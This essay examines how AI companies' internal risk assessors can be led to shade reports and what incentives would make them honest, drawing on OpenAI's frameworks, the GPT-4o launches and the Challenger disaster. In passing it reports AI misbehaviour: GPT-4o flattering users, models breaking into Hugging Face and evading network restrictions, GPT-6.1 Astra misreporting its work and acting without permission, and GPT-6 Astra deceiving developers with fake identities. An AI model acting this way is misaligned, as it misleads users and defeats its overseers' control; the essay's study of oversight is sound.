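# Designing incentives so that AI companies' internal risk assessors report downside scenarios honestly

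## How AI companies assess their own risks, and why the reports can be shaded

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before such a company releases a model, its staff test whether the model could do serious damage, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer networks. They record their findings in a risk assessment, along with their judgement of how much danger remains once the company's precautions are in place. An employee who makes these judgements is a risk assessor.

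Many developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which itself tests AI models. A framework is only as good as the assessments behind it, and the people who write those assessments work for a company that wants to ship the model. An assessor who finds a danger has to report it to the managers who decide the assessor's pay and promotion. What arrangements would lead the assessor to report the danger as they see it?

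### From draft to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is fairly typical of how AI companies assess risk. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of threat.

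Staff begin with automated tests, each with a warning score that the company chose in advance. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies or attacks by a red team (people who try to break a system to find its flaws). For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the precautions against each, the evidence that those precautions work, and the remaining risk. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger precautions.

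The panel only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the panel's members and chair to renewable one-year terms, and it can decide without the panel's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The matter therefore reaches people who do not owe their role in the process to the chief executive only at the last stage, when board members see it.

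Other companies vary the details. The table draws on the frameworks that METR compared.

| Company | Work on the assessment | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Staff send up their test results with a recommendation | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | The testing team reports any crossed threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Senior leadership |
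| Meta | Research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed | A leadership team |
| Cohere | Staff run the final tests and evaluations | The chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| Naver | A working group chooses which issues to raise | The board or its risk management committee |

In most rows of the table, an executive with a stake in the product makes the decision or is the first to hear bad news. Naver's board decides, but only on issues that a working group has chosen to escalate. At Magic, a small developer of coding models, the engineering team runs the benchmark tests that would trigger closer scrutiny. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, comes closer to having what banks call a control function, a unit that checks the units that earn the money. Its oversight panel consists of two officers for responsible AI, the head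 of technology risk, and the general counsel.

It can even be unclear who drafts a company's risk reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The findings in these reports can delay a company's work and cost it money. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing, and announced that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September,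 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and the need for stronger safeguards before release. A rating one level lower would have cost OpenAI far less, and everyone who works on such an assessment knows this before they start.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not test scores alone, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A purely mechanical rule would often be wrong, because the automated tests only approximate the danger and a high score does not prove that a model could do real harm. But the more a conclusion rests on judgement, the harder it is for anyone else to show that the assessor distorted it.

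### Honest reporting, shading and over-warning

Honest reporting means stating one's actual belief, which is different from being pessimistic. An assessor who thinks a danger has a 2% chance and writes 2% is honest, even if colleagues find the figure complacent. Writing 10% to be on the safe side would make the report more cautious but less honest.

Caution belongs in the decision about how to respond to a risk estimate. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This is completely honest as long as the assessors write "we cannot rule it out" and leave it to the decision-makers to act as if it had. If the assessors overstate the risk to be safe and the decision-makers then add their own safety margin, nobody can tell how large the total margin is.

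An honest risk assessment can still be wrong. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If that account is right, the misjudgement was sincere, and the remedy would be better tests rather than different incentives. Outsiders need a dated record of what the assessors believed at the time to tell a sincere misjudgement from a convenient one.

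Shading means reporting a risk as smaller than the assessor believes it is. Only the crudest form involves writing down a false number. For example, an assessor might believe there is a 10% chance that the company's tests have missed a serious danger in a new model, namely that it could guide an amateur through a hazardous laboratory procedure.

- The assessor could write 3%.
- The assessor could leave out the number and write that the remaining risk "appears limited".
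- Most of the worry may concern people who split a request across several accounts. The assessor could describe only a single user with a single account, and so omit the downside case (a worked-out description of how things could go badly) that matters most.
- The assessor could give the testers two days instead of the usual ten and report, truthfully, that they found nothing.
- The model may score 64 on a test with a warning line at 60. The assessor could argue in the final draft that 70 was always the more sensible line.

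The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that AI safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that are common in aviation and nuclear power (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). When assessors don't have to give a probability, they can easily understate a risk through vague wording without stating a false number.

A weak test is even harder to spot, because every sentence in the resulting report may be true. METR warns that testers who make no dedicated effort to draw out a model's full abilities may significantly underestimate them, since better prompts, extra training and access to tools can all raise performance. According to Bengio and colleagues, the results of a red-team exercise also depend on who takes part, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. Budgets and deadlines limit all of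 these choices, so an assessor who wants a reassuring result can get one by accepting the budget without complaint.

Moving a threshold is sometimes legitimate. OpenAI allows itself to relax its required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It can do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement distinguishes this from an assessor quietly moving a threshold to fit a result.

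The opposite fault is over-warning, which means reporting a risk as larger than the assessor believes it is, usually to avoid blame. Habitual over-warning ruins the reports, as the arithmetic below shows, though in a single case it may be the safer mistake.

### When shading pays

Go back to the assessor with the 10% belief. Suppose that saying so would cost the assessor 20 units, counting the smaller bonus, the loss of standing with colleagues and the fall in the value of company shares if the launch slips. Shading avoids that cost. It carries a cost of its own, 300 units, but only if the harm occurs and someone traces it back to the report. The chance of tracing is 20%. The expected cost of shading is then

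0.10 × 0.20 × 300 = 6 units.

The assessor gives up 20 units by being honest and faces an expected penalty of 6 for shading, so shading leaves the assessor 14 units ahead on average. No one needs to be wicked for this to happen. The penalty is fifteen times the gain, but it fails to deter shading because it arrives only after two unlikely events in a row.

The numbers are invented and the calculation leaves out assessors' consciences, but it helps in comparing remedies. One remedy is to reduce the 20 that an assessor loses by reporting honestly. If the bonus does not depend on the launch and bad news does not hurt a career, that loss may fall below 6, the expected penalty for shading, and the assessor no longer gains by shading. Another is to make shaded reports easier to trace to the assessor, for example with signed and dated estimates. For this to be enough by itself, the chance of tracing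 must exceed about 67%, since 0.10 × 0.67 × 300 is roughly 20.

The company could instead add a back-check, in which someone else repeats a sample of the assessor's work to see whether the first report was true. Suppose an assessor caught shading is penalized 100 units. The expected penalty must exceed the gap of 14 units, so the back-check must catch shading more than 14% of the time. The company can also combine these measures. If it halves what the assessor loses by reporting honestly, to 10 units, the gap falls to 4 and a catch rate just above 4% is enough.

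The remedies differ a good deal in how well they cope with rare dangers. With everything else unchanged, other beliefs give the following figures.

| Assessor's belief that the harm will occur | Expected cost of shading | Tracing needed to deter it | Back-check catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 22% | 2% |
| 10% | 6 | 67% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.6 | Impossible | 19.4% |

If an assessor puts the chance of disaster at 1%, even certain tracing produces an expected loss of only 3 units, well short of 20. Most catastrophic risks from AI belong in that last row, if assessors' beliefs are about that low. Accountability after the event can therefore do little about the dangers that matter most. A back-check still works for these risks because it can be done before a disaster happens.

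The obvious alternative, a much heavier penalty for missed dangers, can make assessors raise the alarm too readily. Suppose the report can say only "serious danger" or "no serious danger", and the company wants to hear the first whenever the assessor puts the chance at 10% or more. With a penalty of 300, the assessor raises the alarm only above 33%, which is far too late. A penalty of 1,000 puts the switching point at exactly 10%. But nobody at the company can work out that figure, because nobody knows how much the assessor really loses by being honest or how likely a missed danger is to be traced back to them. After a scandal, the company is tempted to set the penalty much higher. At 100,000, the switching point drops to 0.1%. An assessor who believes the chance is 0.2% then expects to lose 40 units by staying quiet and 20 by sounding the alarm, and so sounds it even though the company wants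 to hear it only at 10% or more.

Managers then get the same warning for a 0.2% danger as for a 40% one. They will probably learn to ignore both.

The first remedy, reducing the penalty for reporting bad news, can encourage false alarms when combined with a penalty for missed dangers. If the company removes the first penalty entirely and keeps even the modest penalty of 300 for missed dangers, an assessor with any doubt at all does best to warn. Protection for bad news therefore needs to be paired with some penalty for false alarms. A back-check can supply one if it penalises exaggeration as well as shading. So can a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts that gives assessors the best expected score when they state their true beliefs.

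### Why the reader cannot simply correct for the bias

A manager who knows that assessors shade their reports can't undo the shading by adjusting the numbers. Suppose an assessor always knocks off ten points and the manager adds ten back. Once the assessor expects the correction, the assessor knocks off twenty, the manager adds twenty, and the numbers soon become meaningless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a founding paper in the economics of communication, shows that some of a sender's information is lost when the sender and reader want different things and the sender can say anything without penalty or being checked. More tends to be lost as their interests move apart.

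Suppose, in a version of their worked example, that a model's true danger is a score from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The reader wants precautions to match the score. The assessor wants them 10 points lower, and both dislike a miss in proportion to its square. In the most informative stable arrangement, the assessor can convey only whether the score is above or below 70, and the reader responds with the midpoint of that range, 35 or 85. At a score of exactly 70, the assessor wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Below 70 the assessor prefers to report "low", and above it "high". Both messages are therefore true, but they are so crude that a model at 5 gets the same report as a model at 65.

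In general, the assessor can convey *N* separate grades only if 2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × the gap between the two parties' wishes is less than 100. A gap of 2 points allows five grades. At 25 points or more, the assessor can convey no information. In this theory, the reader is never fooled on average, because they know about the bias and allow for it. But they lose detail, including the ability to tell a bad model from a very bad one.

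The theory is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company can check some of what its assessors write. But it also assumes that the reader wants the truth, and a manager with a launch date may not. Even when the manager is fair-minded, an assessor has a reason to agree with them, because what the assessor writes now may affect how others judge their ability later. Economists call this incentive "career concerns".

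Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a model is safe. Half of all assessors are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half do no better than a coin toss. The manager cannot tell which kind this assessor is. If assessors report what they find, the manager expects a good one to call the model safe 74% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. A report of "safe" therefore raises the manager's estimate of the chance that the assessor is good from 50% to about 60%, while a report of "dangerous" lowers it to about 34%. The manager is being reasonable and does not intend to punish anyone, but an assessor who can do this calculation, or who has watched colleagues' careers, will be tempted to report "safe".

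Assessors have less incentive to agree with their manager when the truth comes out quickly, because the manager can judge them by results. A weather forecaster, for example, gains little by agreeing with the boss about tomorrow's rain. With rare disasters, the truth may take years to emerge, if it ever does, so a manager has few ways to judge assessors other than by whether they agree with him or her.

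### The incentives on the company

The manager who wants to ship responds to incentives too. Bengio and colleagues found that leadership commitment and incentive structures often affect how risk management policies work in practice, but they give no measurement of the size of the effect. They also cite, without endorsing it, an argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment.

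Their account of the market is more specific and closely matches the payoff example. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, which corresponds to the 20 units on a larger scale. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, arrive late and are hard to trace to a particular design choice, which corresponds to the 20% chance of tracing. A board that did the same calculation for the whole company might well get the same answer as the assessor. If so, better incentives for assessors will not be enough, since an honest report can still go to someone with good reasons to set it aside.

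As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. External checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks were also limited, partly because little information was public and no standard audit existed. Since then, Anthropic has had an outside body comment publicly on its periodic Risk Report. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site on its premises. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, because outside assessors can also have career interests.

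## OpenAI's GPT-4o releases: testing under launch pressure

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it over the following year. The first release and a 2025 update are unusually well-documented cases of testing in conflict with a launch, though nobody has shown that an assessor lied in either. Testers had about a week to assess the model before OpenAI released it in 2024. The following year, OpenAI released the update even though some testers had doubts they could not quantify.

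### May 2024: the date came first

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure for catastrophic dangers because leaders had already set the launch date. Before the tests began, the company had invited staff to a launch party.

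OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the tests had taken a single week, which was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been squeezed and the team was rethinking its approach. Both sides therefore accept that testing took a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough.

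The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the staff had nine days for testing, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to talk people into changing their beliefs or doing something dangerous. OpenAI's published rating for persuasion, in August 2024, was "medium", and its rules at the time allowed release at that level. Longer testing might therefore have changed nothing, but OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before anyone could know that.

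Finding nothing in a short test is much weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in a long one. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that a serious danger exists, and each day of testing has a 20% chance of exposing it if it does. After five days without a find, the chance that it exists falls to about 3.5%, and after ten days to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, and they favor the short test because they assume testers are as likely to find something on the first day as on the tenth. Some dangers take much longer to find. A person who had tested GPT-4, the 2023 predecessor, told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

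That remark appeared in an April 2025 article about how far testing times had shrunk. GPT-4's testers had six months. By 2025, according to eight people familiar with the process, OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days, and some testers of o3, then close to release, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Faster tests do justify shorter testing periods, but automation does little to shorten a laboratory study with human volunteers, the kind of work OpenAI's framework calls for when automated tests raise a concern.

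A fixed launch date also makes it harder for assessors to be honest. An assessor who needs another week can take it if the launch waits for the tests, but if the date is fixed, they have to ask senior managers to postpone a public event, perhaps with no better reason than that the work is unfinished.

### April 2025: users liked it and some testers did not

The second episode began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A week later the company explained what had gone wrong in a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

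The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The combined version then went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
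| Offline evaluations | Scores for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff's impressions after long use | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

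OpenAI described only the safety evaluations among these checks as "blocking", meaning that a failure stops the launch. It also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

The company then had to decide whether to withhold the update, in its own words, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

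OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and conceded that the testers had noticed something its measurements missed. Treating the user test as evidence against their worry was an error of reasoning as well as judgement, because people often enjoy flattery and the test was likely to go well whether or not the model flattered them. Worse, OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted such ratings among the signs that the model was ready.

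Suppose one update in five has a serious flattery problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a problem from 20% to about 43%. If users like 90% of the flattering updates and 70% of the sound ones, the good user test then raises the chance to about 49%. Nobody at OpenAI had such figures, but anyone who expects users to like flattery at least as much as candour should not have been reassured by the good user test.

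OpenAI also admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not included any of that work in its pre-launch tests. The company defended itself on one point, writing that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

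A November 2025 New York Times report by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries casts some doubt on that defence. Citing employees, they wrote that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They also reported that users in the trial had been more likely to return daily. If they are right, the testers' concern was more specific than OpenAI acknowledged, and the competing benefit was commercial.

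The evidence fits what many critics infer, that OpenAI knowingly preferred engagement to its users' welfare, but it also fits a company that trusted its usual measurements because they had usually been right. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, so the launch pressure of May 2024 may have played no part. It clearly mattered that OpenAI had measured the benefit, while the worry rested on a feeling. A manager can defend a decision based on measurements much more easily than one based on a colleague's unease, even if the measurements don't address what the colleague is worried about.

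The burden of proof decided the launch, because the uneasy testers had to show that the update was bad and nobody had to show that it was sound. With the chance of a problem near even, the company would ship the update under a rule of "launch unless someone proves harm" and keep it back under a rule of "hold until someone shows it is sound." Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, were in much the same position before the Challenger launch. Assessors who learn that unease without data gets overruled will tend to stop reporting it, or will report it too mildly to cause trouble. The testers who said "slightly off" may have been describing exactly what they felt, or saying only what they thought they could get away with.

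### The exit agreements

An assessor who loses an argument inside a company can leave and make it in public, but until May 2024 OpenAI made that very expensive. Four days after the GPT-4o launch, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it for life and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, left without signing and believed he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

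Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

The threat could still deter former staff even though OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know that the company would hold back. The secrecy clause also made it hard for them to share their experiences with one another.

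The agreements also affected people who had no plans to leave. In the earlier example, an assessor who understated a 10% risk faced an expected penalty of 6 units, based on a 20% chance that someone would trace the harm back to the report. Much of that chance comes from colleagues who know what the assessor really thought and are free to say so later. If silence agreements cut the chance of tracing to 10%, the expected penalty drops to 3 units. Similarly, a manager who overrules an honest assessor has less to fear if an agreement deters the assessor from talking about it.

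Withdrawing the agreements removed that threat, but departing assessors still owe OpenAI confidentiality, and most of what they know about a model's dangers is confidential. They may say they lost confidence in the company but be unable to say which test worried them. Whether they can take the details to a regulator depends on whistleblower law, which California has since extended to some AI company staff.

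### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking one. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, OpenAI might not have launched the April update. Other changes included new tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteer users.

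A commitment like this depends on who applies it. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and OpenAI describes its members as leaders from across the company. Flattery also falls outside the three kinds of capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so the group had no threshold to apply to the April update.

The process had grown by November 2026, when OpenAI described it in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's staff in their ordinary work, and public release. It needs a safety review to move to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

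Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning how closely it behaves as its developers intend, and how easily developers can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during staff use. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

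The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if people disagree, the group decides. A worried employee can therefore seek disclosure without depending on a single manager, although the decision in a dispute still rests with a group of company leaders.

OpenAI has gone furthest on the burden of proof in a paper it published on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, as in other safety-critical industries. Under such a rule, those who want to continue training have to make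 the argument, and a tester with concerns only needs to find a flaw in it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.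 OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, whereas poor results on such tests have now helped to stop a flagship release. The decision was also commercially costly. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it came the day before OpenAI's developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts that OpenAI was merely drumming up interest, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

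Still, these findings were easy to act on. They came from tests and showed a decline from the previous model, so nobody had to argue about what score was acceptable. The timing also made them harder to ignore. In July another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. On 20 September an agent in training got round its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public during that halt. If leaders had released a model with poor alignment scores that week and it had then caused harm, people would almost certainly have traced the harm to them, which is not usually the case.

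The model that OpenAI did release, GPT-6 Astra, gives another reason for caution, because a model can evidently pass OpenAI's checks and still behave in ways that worry outside testers. OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that could block even internal use. Yet on the day of the shelving, as Jackson recounts, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The result is harder to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

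The shelving is therefore good evidence that a clear, measured finding can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but weak evidence about assessors' incentives. A company with poor incentives might well have made the same decision that September. Nothing OpenAI has published about the decision suggests that the company changed how it pays its assessors or who appoints the panel above them. Jackson credits the company but still thinks it reckless to leave such decisions to private firms, since they still stand to profit from having the best model on the market, and competitors may be less careful.

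A harder test would be a repeat of April 2025, when scores were good and users were happy, but a few experienced testers felt that something was wrong. If OpenAI has held back a model in such a case, it would have had little reason to announce it. The company could settle much of the question by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations alongside leaders' decisions, including those that overruled the group.

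## The Challenger and Columbia accidents: separating safety judgement from schedule

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets told NASA that the next morning would be too cold to launch. Like OpenAI's testers in April 2025, they could not quantify their concern, and managers overruled them. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after managers refused engineers' requests for images of its damaged wing. Investigators questioned the people involved in both decisions and published their answers, so outsiders know far more about these decisions than about any release of an AI model.

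### The night before the Challenger launch

The boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol made the boosters under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had leaked past the first seal in some joints and left jet-black grease behind it. The forecast for the Challenger launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

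*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on Challenger, reconstructs the evening before the launch. On a conference call that began at 8.45 pm, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Someone objected that another flight had leaked at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get data on the resilience of the rubber seals since October.

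George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said such a rule might force NASA to wait until April.

Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and was gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol rejoined the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA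 manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Lund explained in his testimony that Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it could not.

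Nobody could have proved that the seals were bound to fail, because earlier seals had leaked and still held. But it was possible to make a useful estimate of the risk. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of all the earlier flights, including those with undamaged seals. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch. Thiokol's engineers were right about the danger but had only an afternoon to prepare their case.

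### How the warning shrank

The objection lost force each time someone passed it on.

| Who | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The company should not launch below 53°F |
| Mulloy and his manager at Marshall | Thiokol had advised against launching, then changed its recommendation |
| The director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold, and the two organisations had resolved it |
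| The shuttle programme manager, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters | Nothing about the objection |

At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy spoke to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about whether ships could recover the spent boosters in rough seas, but did not mention the seals. He later testified that the seal problem was for his level to resolve, that Thiokol and Marshall had settled it, and that the launch broke no rule. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people responsible for the launch would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

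The officials above Mulloy had been missing facts for months, though nobody had to write anything false for that to happen. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know about it. His project also did not classify damage to the rings as an "anomaly", so the damage never triggered the system that would have sent Aldrich a report after each flight.

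### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked how likely NASA thought it was to lose a shuttle. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

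The split between engineers and managers was less clear for individual parts. For the main engines, engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers could evidently be overly optimistic too, at least when their employer sold the part.

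NASA's officials could have checked their number against the record of past rockets. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 probably could not be achieved. The officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

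NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011, or about one in every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. With only two losses, the record is compatible with an average risk anywhere between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 500, but it rules out management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

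NASA analysts later used everything they had learned from the programme to estimate that the risk was roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights and fell to about 1 in 90 by the end. The early figure may be somewhat high, since a constant risk of 1 in 10 would have left only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger. But if it is even roughly right, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were also much too optimistic about those flights, and no one has suggested that they were lying.

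### Did the managers believe it?

Feynman offered two possible reasons for management's figure. Officials may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, which would be shading. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers followed their own rules on the night before the launch and sincerely believed the flight was acceptably safe. She called the process that led to this belief "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, explains that people redefined an anomaly as normal in small steps. A seal comes back damaged, and engineers analyse the damage and find a reason to think it tolerable. The next flight returns safely, which seems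 to confirm the analysis. When a worse case turns up, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design.

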